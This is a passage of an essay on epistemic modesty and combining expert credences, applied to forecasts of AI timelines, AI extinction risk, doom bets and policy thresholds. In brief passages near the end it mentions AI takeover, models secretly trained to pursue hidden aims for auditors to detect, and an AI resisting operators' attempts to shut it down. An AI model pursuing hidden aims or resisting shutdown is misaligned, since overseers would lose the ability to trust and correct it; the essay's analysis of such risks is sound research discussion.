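Odds of 0.63 to 1 are a credence of about 39%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters much more for very unlikely claims. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million, the plain average is about 1 in 200, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 10,000. The plain average depends almost entirely on the expert who gives the higher probability.

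Both methods make most sense when everyone has seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently. If the three people started at 50% and then each found separate evidence, the first person's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4 and each of the others' had a ratio of ¼. Independent ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼, which gives a credence of 20%. A person who averaged would then change their mind too little. It therefore helps to know how people arrived at their opinions before combining them.

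### Keeping two credences

Lewis separates the credence that a person's own reasoning supports from the one they hold after taking everyone else's opinions into account. In the example these are 80% and 40%. The person should bet according to the 40%, but the 80% is usually more useful to others combining opinions. If people report only the adjusted figure, others will count the same opinions twice.

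Suppose ten people take turns estimating the probability that a claim is true. The first says 80%. The other nine each think the evidence supports 20%, but before speaking they average their own figure with all the figures they have heard. The second says 50%. The third averages 80%, 50% and 20% and also says 50%, as does everyone after that. The average of the ten original opinions is only 26%. The first speaker's opinion keeps half the weight in every later answer because each new speaker counts it again as part of the others' figures.

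A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* says that people outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities rarely try to separate the two figures, and thinks this helps explain why excessive modesty and overconfident reactions against it are both common.

In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust gives another reason for people to keep their own opinions. He imagines a jury of 99 people who vote without discussing the case. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so every juror should trust the majority over themselves. But if they all copied one respected juror, the verdict would be right only 60% of the time. Daoust concludes that jurors may keep using standards they know to be worse than the group's, because the group's reliability depends on their doing so.

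The result also requires each juror to be right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Where specialists meet that condition, a field gains from having members who work things out for themselves, even if each of them would be wise to bet on the consensus.

### Does modesty defeat itself?

Lewis says that only a minority of epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge and belief, accept views like his. It seems that a modest person should therefore defer to the majority and stop being modest. Lewis replies that people should be modest about everything except modesty itself, and admits that this is inelegant. Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010.

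Christensen finds the exemption hard to justify. Philosophers reach a theory of belief by the same fallible reasoning they use for everything else. Someone certain of modesty would have to explain how they found a truth that so many experts missed.

His own solution is that a modest person can lose confidence in modesty and still practise it. He imagines a student, Modini, who is 95% confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a famous puzzle about rational choice. She learns that just over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and over 20% favour the other answer, so she lowers her confidence to 75%. Then more advanced students convince her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She now thinks her 75% is irrational, but she keeps it. Many philosophers say it can't be rational to hold a belief one considers irrational, a condition they call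 epistemic akrasia.

One defence of Modini is that she would rather be accurate than rational. Christensen argues that this defence works only on some measures of accuracy. The Brier score squares the gap between a credence and the truth, but a simpler measure uses the gap itself. If the chance that her answer is right is 75%, the average penalties are:

| Measure | Keeping 75% | Returning to 95% |
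|---|---|---|
| Squared gap | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| Plain gap | 0.375 | 0.275 |

If accuracy is measured by the plain gap, she should expect 95% to be more accurate. Philosophers also disagree about which measure is right, so a modest student who met several able defenders of the plain gap would lean towards it and no longer have the defence.

Christensen concludes that Modini doesn't need to revise her 75% credence. People who learn that they are short of oxygen should revise their answers because they have probably made a mistake, whether or not they think of the answers as "irrational". Modini has learned only that her credence breaks a rule about ignoring one's fallibility, which gives her no reason to think 75% is the wrong credence for the puzzle. This seems to answer the charge that modesty contradicts itself, though it does not show that modesty is correct.

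*Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post, describes a related problem. Any method of reasoning might be flawed, so people should be somewhat less confident than their method implies. But the corrected method might also be flawed, and if they keep correcting it, they will end up believing very little. For instance, if each correction moves a credence halfway to 50%, 80% becomes 65%, then 57.5%. The post leaves the problem unsolved. Part of the answer may be that correcting repeatedly for the same doubt is another form of double counting. Evidence that someone is fallible should lower their confidence only once, unless they get further evidence.

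### When outsiders can spot a mistake

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against modesty, saying that the case for deferring depends on whether someone who notices an error can profit by correcting it. If shares in a large company were obviously too cheap, traders would buy them until the price rose, so an amateur who thinks the price is wrong is probably mistaken. But someone who knows better than a hospital's doctors can't make a similar profit by saving more patients, so errors in medicine can survive even when some people have noticed them.

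He sorts the causes of such errors into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision don't benefit from getting it right. Sometimes those who know the answer can't prove it to those who need it. And sometimes everyone would be better off if they all changed their behaviour together, but nobody gains by changing alone.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan, which some economists had long accused of creating too little money. Its governors stood to gain little personally from correcting the policy, and outsiders could not profit from correcting it for them. To side with the critics, Yudkowsky only had to judge which of two groups of experts to believe, which is easier for an outsider than discovering the error through original economics.

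Another example is his wife's severe winter depression, which ordinary light boxes had not relieved. He found no studies of much brighter lighting, so he hung more than a hundred bulbs in their home, and she improved. One person's improvement, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that the lights helped. But the experiment was cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, so even a small chance of success justified it.

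A reader's comment on a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, disputes a third example, in which Yudkowsky treated a complaint with an imported antifungal after a doctor had missed the cause. The reader points out that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and expect patients to return if the treatment fails. Someone who knows that it failed has "a large informational edge" over the doctor. On this reading, Yudkowsky did better because he had newer information, so the example is a much less serious criticism of medicine.

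Yudkowsky also argues that strong modesty has absurd consequences. People who are dreaming often think they are awake, so someone who could consider only the fact that they think they are awake should put the chance that they are asleep at about a third. This is a good objection to a rule that makes people ignore everything specific about their situation. It is much weaker against Lewis's version, which allows people to weigh opinions by knowledge and ability. Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. Lewis gives theism a probability of about 10%, after discounting the many believers who did not reach their view independently.

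Reviewers of the book mostly accepted its general point. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* found it fairly obvious that outsiders are sometimes right, and its author had never encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. Lewis, however, comes close to that position. *Book review* (2017) adds that people who claim to see problems that most voters would miss need decent evidence of their ability.

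A more serious difficulty is that almost any fringe group can tell a story about bad incentives. Ivermectin's supporters could say that companies had little reason to test an old, cheap drug because nobody would make much money from it. That was plausible, but large trials found no meaningful benefit. Bad incentives explain how an error could survive, but someone still has to show that the experts made an error. Lewis adds that incentives rarely push experts directly away from the truth, since even a company that cares only about sales finds it easier to sell a drug that works.

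### Arguments that convince too easily

Scott Alexander, whose review of ivermectin relied on his own reading of the studies, has also explained why people should often refuse to be persuaded. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world as a young man. It seemed obviously correct until he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, but the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other unorthodox historians, who were equally persuasive but whose theories contradicted each other.

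Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should stop trying. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), and he should stay with the consensus. He doesn't apply this to every subject. Anyone attracted to a fringe claim can use his test by reading the best case for two or three incompatible theories and seeing whether each one is convincing in turn.

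Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes a different mistake in *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"* (2019). He was better at finding holes in other people's arguments than in his own. Between 2010 and 2014, he thought the usual arguments against worrying about AI were stupid, and he still thinks so. But his own picture of the danger was badly oversimplified. He expected someone to build a single AI that improved itself and took control, and hadn't considered slower progress or powerful AI that did not rewrite itself. He noticed the same pattern in his views on farm animals, economic policy, immigration and bicycle theft.

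Showing that the usual view is wrong doesn't show which alternative is right, and a detailed alternative is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. If a story has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story is only about 33% likely. Shlegeris thinks he should have said that something like his story would probably happen, in one of several ways that he couldn't choose between. He also worries that people are bad at explaining what they have learned from experience. A custom may be sensible even if everyone who defends it gives a silly reason.

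His account shows how someone can apply Yudkowsky's method correctly and still go wrong. An outsider may correctly see that a field has made a mistake, and why nobody has fixed it, but not know what to believe instead.

### Who is an expert on a new question?

Lewis's rule is easiest to follow when a question clearly belongs to one field, and he admits that many do not. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that nobody could soon build a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. The physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Someone who wanted to defer to the experts first had to realise that the question was about physics, and they could hardly do that without learning some physics.

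Lewis suggests looking at what happens when members of different fields talk to each other. If explosives specialists changed their minds after meeting the physicists, but the physicists didn't change theirs, outsiders should side with the physicists. Outsiders can also look at what well-informed third parties do. The American and German governments both paid for research on atomic bombs, so their advisers presumably took the physicists seriously.

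Another approach is to trust specialists only on the part of a question they know. Lewis describes astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they had no special knowledge of whether an engine could supply it. A modest person could have accepted the shared calculation and asked the rocket scientists about the engine.

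People can also avoid deferring to a field by choosing which experts to count. Averaging the opinions on Mbeki's AIDS panel would have produced a view far from the field's consensus. Lewis complained that effective altruists and rationalists often did something similar, ignoring specialists and deferring to a few admired thinkers in their own circles. Garfinkel later criticised such deference to Yudkowsky.

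It also matters how many of the experts have examined the claim instead of applying a rule of thumb. On a new question, few may have done so, as with expert panels on AI. When the best-informed people disagree and nobody can tell whom to trust, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. This applies equally to people who are sure an alarming claim is false and to those who believe it.

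## How far the argument bears on AI timelines and risk

People who admit that their reasoning about AI might be wrong should become less extreme, whichever side they are on. Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities, guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million a year, or about one in a million for the decade. The forecaster Nuño Sempere describes meeting someone who gave a 96% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2070. Suppose each of them allows a 10% chance of having made a basic mistake, in which case the right answer would be 5%. Leaving aside that their dates differ, their credences become:

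90% × 0.0001% + 10% × 5% ≈ 0.5%

90% × 96% + 10% × 5% ≈ 87%

The sceptic's risk estimate rises about five-thousandfold, and the believer's estimated chance of survival rises from 4% to 13%. But risks of 0.5% and 87% still justify very different policies, so humility alone won't make the two sides agree.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best-known sceptics, argues that catastrophe scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he only needs the trend to continue. He adds that Pinker has seemed to find further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. Alexander is an angry opponent, but if his account is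 fair, Pinker should be less sure that progress will stop. This does not affect Pinker's point about experiments. An AI that had to test its ideas in the physical world would gain power more slowly than one that could work everything out by thinking.

Sempere is skeptical of high estimates of AI risk. A small, clever community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, but no comparable group has worked on the arguments against, because people who find the idea silly go off and do something else. Newcomers will therefore find the worried side better prepared whether or not it is right, much as Christian apologists have an answer to every common objection. Sempere also notes that many of the original arguments imagined an AI quite unlike today's systems, and he isn't sure which of them still apply. He thinks a probability of 80% or more for catastrophe within our lifetimes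 is probably incorrect. His own estimate is about 10% by 2070.

### The current forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on what counts as matching them. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey that date was 2061. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

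The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the other 20%. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

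Figures from the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Futures Project suggest much earlier dates. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus users together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams. The AI Futures Project measured progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. At that rate, the 32 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would become 36 to 46 months, putting superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029. That range is calculated from the measured pace and is not the group's own median forecast.

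| Forecasters | What counts | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
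| Metaculus, 2024 | Graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science | 96% before 2040 |
| AI Futures Project's scenario at its measured pace | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent | 2028 to early 2029 |

Experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

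Estimates of catastrophe differ even more, and again the definitions explain part of the gap. AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. An AI that took control of the world without killing anyone would meet the AI Impacts definition but not the one used for the institute's panel. The panel's overall figures in this table come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

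| Forecasters | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 10% (mean 18%) |
| Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related disaster killing over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | The same | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
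| The same, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, argues that the panel's "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030. If so, the slow row overstates the danger in a world where progress really stalls.

Some people inside the companies are far more worried than the panel. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. P(doom) means a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

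In September 2026 the institute also launched a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The models have probably read many of the human estimates, so their forecasts are probably not independent of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how well this skill carries over to unusual ones.

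### Doubt about the model

A forecaster may have two models of AI progress and not know which is right. Suppose that in one of them recent trends continue, which gives a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030. In the other, progress hits a bottleneck and the chance is 15%. With equal weight on each, the forecast is:

½ × 60% + ½ × 15% = 37.5%

Someone who had trusted only the fast model should lower their estimate from 60%, while someone who had trusted only the slow one should raise theirs from 15%. So "your model might be wrong" isn't in itself an argument for later dates.

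Doubt does make a forecast wider. Take a forecaster who gives the milestone a 5% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 95% by 2050. She then decides that her model deserves only half the weight, and splits the rest between a version that runs ten years earlier and one that runs ten years later:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own model | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Ten years earlier | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% |
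| Ten years later | nearly 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Mixture | 15% | 50% | 85% |

A forecaster who becomes less sure of her models might keep her median at 2040 but triple the probability she gives to an AI milestone arriving by 2030 and to it arriving after 2050. A government that needs several years to prepare should therefore worry more about early arrival when forecasters become less certain.

The weights don't have to be equal. Sempere thinks unforeseen events would mostly delay AGI, because a war or a pandemic could interrupt the chip supply. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. If the fast model in the first example had assigned recent results four times the probability that the slow model did, its weight would rise from 50% to 80% and the forecast from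 37.5% to 51%.

The same method applies to estimates of risk, where the choice of average matters more. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argues that means mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The chance of catastrophe is then the plain average, 10.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 2.2%, and an insurer who set premiums by that figure would charge far too little. The lower figure does better summarize what a typical expert thinks. In the discussion of the paper, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

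### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Some people conclude from this uncertainty that nobody should take predictions of doom seriously. The best-known version of this argument is the economist Tyler Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). When people began using the printing press and fossil fuels, nobody had much idea what they would lead to, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He concludes that all specific scenarios, including extinction, are "pretty unlikely". He also warns that people who argue about the distant future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could go wrong than how a changed world would work.

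Cowen thinks the unusual stability that most Americans have known is ending anyway, so we can't keep things as they are. He argues that AI could bring enormous benefits and help with other dangers, and that if America waits, China may build it first. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused him of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't tell how the conclusion was supposed to follow, so he tried three ways of filling the gap and tested them on an imaginary alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching the Earth:

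- **Very few things have ever threatened to wipe out humanity, so the base rate is low.** But there is no base rate for alien starships, or for machines more intelligent than people.
- **There are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one, so its chance is 1%.** But anyone could lower the figure further by inventing more harmless outcomes, such as aliens who want to hand out gingerbread.
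- **Nobody has proved the danger, so we should assume it is zero.** Alexander says doctors made this mistake in early 2020, when they took a lack of studies as a reason to think the new coronavirus did not spread between people.

Scott Alexander is right that uncertainty does not imply safety. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and wanted Tyler Cowen to give a probability too instead of calling the risk "distant".

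Cowen said that refusing to go ahead is also dangerous, not quite that everything would be fine. The starship example doesn't refute this claim about the alternatives, because nobody has to decide whether to build the starship. But comparing the alternatives takes at least rough probabilities, so someone who is agnostic about every scenario can't tell whether going ahead quickly is safer than going slowly. Cowen rules out trying to stop history, but going slowly is a different option.

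People can also predict a failure without predicting everything else about a technology. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives the example of engineers, who can warn that a certain design of nuclear power plant might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Whether arguments about AI are as good as the engineers' calculations is a separate question, and Cowen's historical examples don't settle it.

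People who believe AI is dangerous sometimes make the opposite mistake of inferring a substantial risk from ignorance, which can't establish that the risk is 10% any more than it can establish that the risk is tiny. In an exchange in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Robin Hanson's critic saw no reason to be more than 90% confident that AI would develop at a survivable pace. Hanson replied, "You only appeal to uncertainty." He thought the feared outcome required several unlikely assumptions, and that showing each to be logically possible was not enough.

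### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom to those people, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction.

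They consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and nothing else is similar enough to count. Astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often larger ones should occur, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile AI specialist's estimate of the risk was at least a hundred times the lower-quartile superforecaster's.

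Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the events they forecast have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, very few are that rare. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration.

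That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A researcher could instead ask only about independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. If a forecaster gave 300 such events a 1% chance each, and those estimates were right, about three should happen. The chance that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions would be enough to show the exaggeration. It would still be unclear whether someone who had done well on rare floods and bank failures could also judge the risk from AI.

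Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think that doing so would probably increase the risk.

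Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk from AI if nobody can estimate that risk. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, defends numerical risk estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. With numbers, people can say how their views would change. In her example, one person gives extinction from AI a one in a million chance and another gives it 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the first would raise their extinction estimate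 to one in a thousand, while the second would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance that an attack leads to extinction already give a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, which is ten times the total that person started with. This supports Hickman's point, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had said "very unlikely" throughout. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, so her argument doesn't provide the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

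Hickman's other example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows forecasters can do well on a question without a large set of past cases. However, they could watch troops gather at the border, and there had been many other wars.

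### Is AI risk like a religious prophecy?

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) compares warnings about AI to a man's announcement that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in twenty years and perhaps in two hundred. The man says we will live in heaven if we prepare and all die if we don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for large investments in AI safety have the same form. People have made many such claims and all have been wrong so far, so he gives arguments of this kind almost no weight.

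One commenter answered with other comparisons. A physicist in 1942 could have warned that atomic weapons were coming and that nobody knew when. A doctor in January 2020 could have warned that a new disease might kill millions. An Aztec scout in 1519 could have reported strangers arriving in giant boats, and a ruler would have been badly wrong to dismiss the report because the priests' prophecies had always failed. Briggs replied that he meant only predictions in which a godlike being brings either heaven or destruction.

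Alexander calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. In his reply to Cowen, he gives two comparisons that lead to very different estimates. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he says that each time a more intelligent human species has appeared, it has wiped out the one before, which suggests a risk near 100%.

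Briggs chooses a reference class by the shape of the story, which isn't very informative because true and false warnings can have the same shape. It is better to ask why past predictions failed and whether the new one has the same flaw. Religious prophecies usually came from scripture or visions, and people had no way to check whether they were on track until the predicted date. People who expected rapid AI progress made predictions that others could check along the way, and several came true. In that respect, their claim is closer to the physicist's warning in 1942.

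The last step, from powerful AI to extinction, fits Briggs's comparison better. Nobody has observed anything like it, believers can postpone the date, and some of them expect something close to paradise if all goes well. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues on similar grounds that warnings about climate change deserve more trust than warnings about AI. A reader responded that scientists first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before temperatures rose. A warning can therefore rest on a sound mechanism before any sign of the disaster appears, but people must be able to test that mechanism.

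Someone who can't choose between the classes can treat them as two models and average their rates, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right comparison. Suppose one in a thousand warnings of Briggs's kind comes true, and one in ten technical warnings does. Equal weights give a starting credence of about 5%. Even someone who is 99% sure that Briggs's class is the right one would start at about 0.2%, twice the rate for that class alone. Both rates are invented, since nobody has counted either class, but the example shows that a credence near zero requires great confidence in the comparison behind it.

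Past false alarms about AI seriously discredit only people who were sure of disaster. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. If the patient takes it and is fine, the doctor still has good reason to warn against a larger dose.

### Why bets on doom need payment in advance

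In the UFO wagers on LessWrong, the believer paid first and hoped to collect later. A bet on human extinction has to work the other way round, because a believer who won would not be alive to collect. The sceptic pays now, and the believer pays back a larger sum if people are still alive at the deadline.

Grilo made such a bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports that aims to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will owe Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028.

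Grilo estimated that shares would have earned about 5% a year above inflation, turning his €10,000 into €12,000. To match that, he needed at least a 60% chance of receiving the full €20,000. Because Grilo thought extinction so unlikely, almost all of his risk was that Colbourn might not pay.

The bet was in effect a loan to Colbourn. Doubling a sum in three years and eight months means paying about 21% interest a year above inflation. One critic pointed out that he could do better by borrowing €10,000 elsewhere, donating it and paying back perhaps €15,000. Doom would cancel an ordinary debt too, so even someone certain of doom should choose the cheaper loan. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious.

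This makes the bet poor evidence of what he believes. The high interest rate might reflect his fear of AI, his trouble with banks or the value of the publicity, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. Another critic worried that the more certain people are of doom, the less reason they have to save for repayment. Colbourn said he was keeping about half his money for the long term, because he gave humanity roughly even odds of surviving the next five years.

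Escrow would protect the sceptic, but the believer's only advantage is being able to use the money before the world ends, and money in escrow can't be spent. So bets on doom mostly have to rely on trust, and they will attract believers who care what happens to their reputations if the world survives.

### From humility to action

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that P(doom) is also hard to use in policy because it depends on what people do about the danger. A government needs to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. A commenter on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a decision.

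Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion. A programme of inspections costs $10 billion and would cut the risk by a tenth. It is worth having if:

probability × 10% × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which is true for any probability above 0.1%. A worldwide halt to AI development costs $5 trillion and would cut the risk by half. By the same calculation, it is worth having only above 10%.

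The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is enough to justify the inspections. The AI researchers' median of 10% only just reaches the threshold for a halt, and their question included outcomes other than extinction. So Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against using these estimates to justify very expensive measures, but a much weaker case against using them to justify measures cheap enough to be worthwhile on nearly every estimate. People who count the loss of all future generations will value survival at far more than $100 trillion, which lowers both thresholds. They then face the old objection that assigning a large enough value to survival can justify almost any measure.

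Past reversals can support the case for the inspections. They give a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million a reason to doubt that figure, and a little doubt is enough to raise it above 0.1%. They also support funding research, which costs little compared with a halt and might show that a halt is unnecessary. But they can't show whether the inspections would cut the risk by a tenth, or whether the true probability is closer to 1% or 50%.

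To estimate the risk from AI, people need evidence about AI systems themselves. For example, researchers could secretly train some models to pursue hidden aims and test whether a team of auditors can identify them. Suppose the auditors detect 95% of these models and wrongly accuse 10% of ordinary ones, then examine a new model and find nothing. They would get that result for 5% of models with hidden aims and 90% of ordinary models, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 18. Someone who had given the new model a 20% chance of having hidden aims should therefore lower that estimate to about 1.4%. No list of past scientific mistakes could justify such a large change. The result would be less reassuring if aims that arise by accident in training are harder to find than planted ones.

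Smaller disasters will also provide evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If one happens, investigators can find out whether the system failed by accident or someone misused it, and how quickly people regained control. But titotal warns in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths from today's AI would be weak evidence about the future systems people fear. A single well-documented case of an AI resisting its operators' attempts to shut it down would be more informative than a hundred deaths from faulty software.
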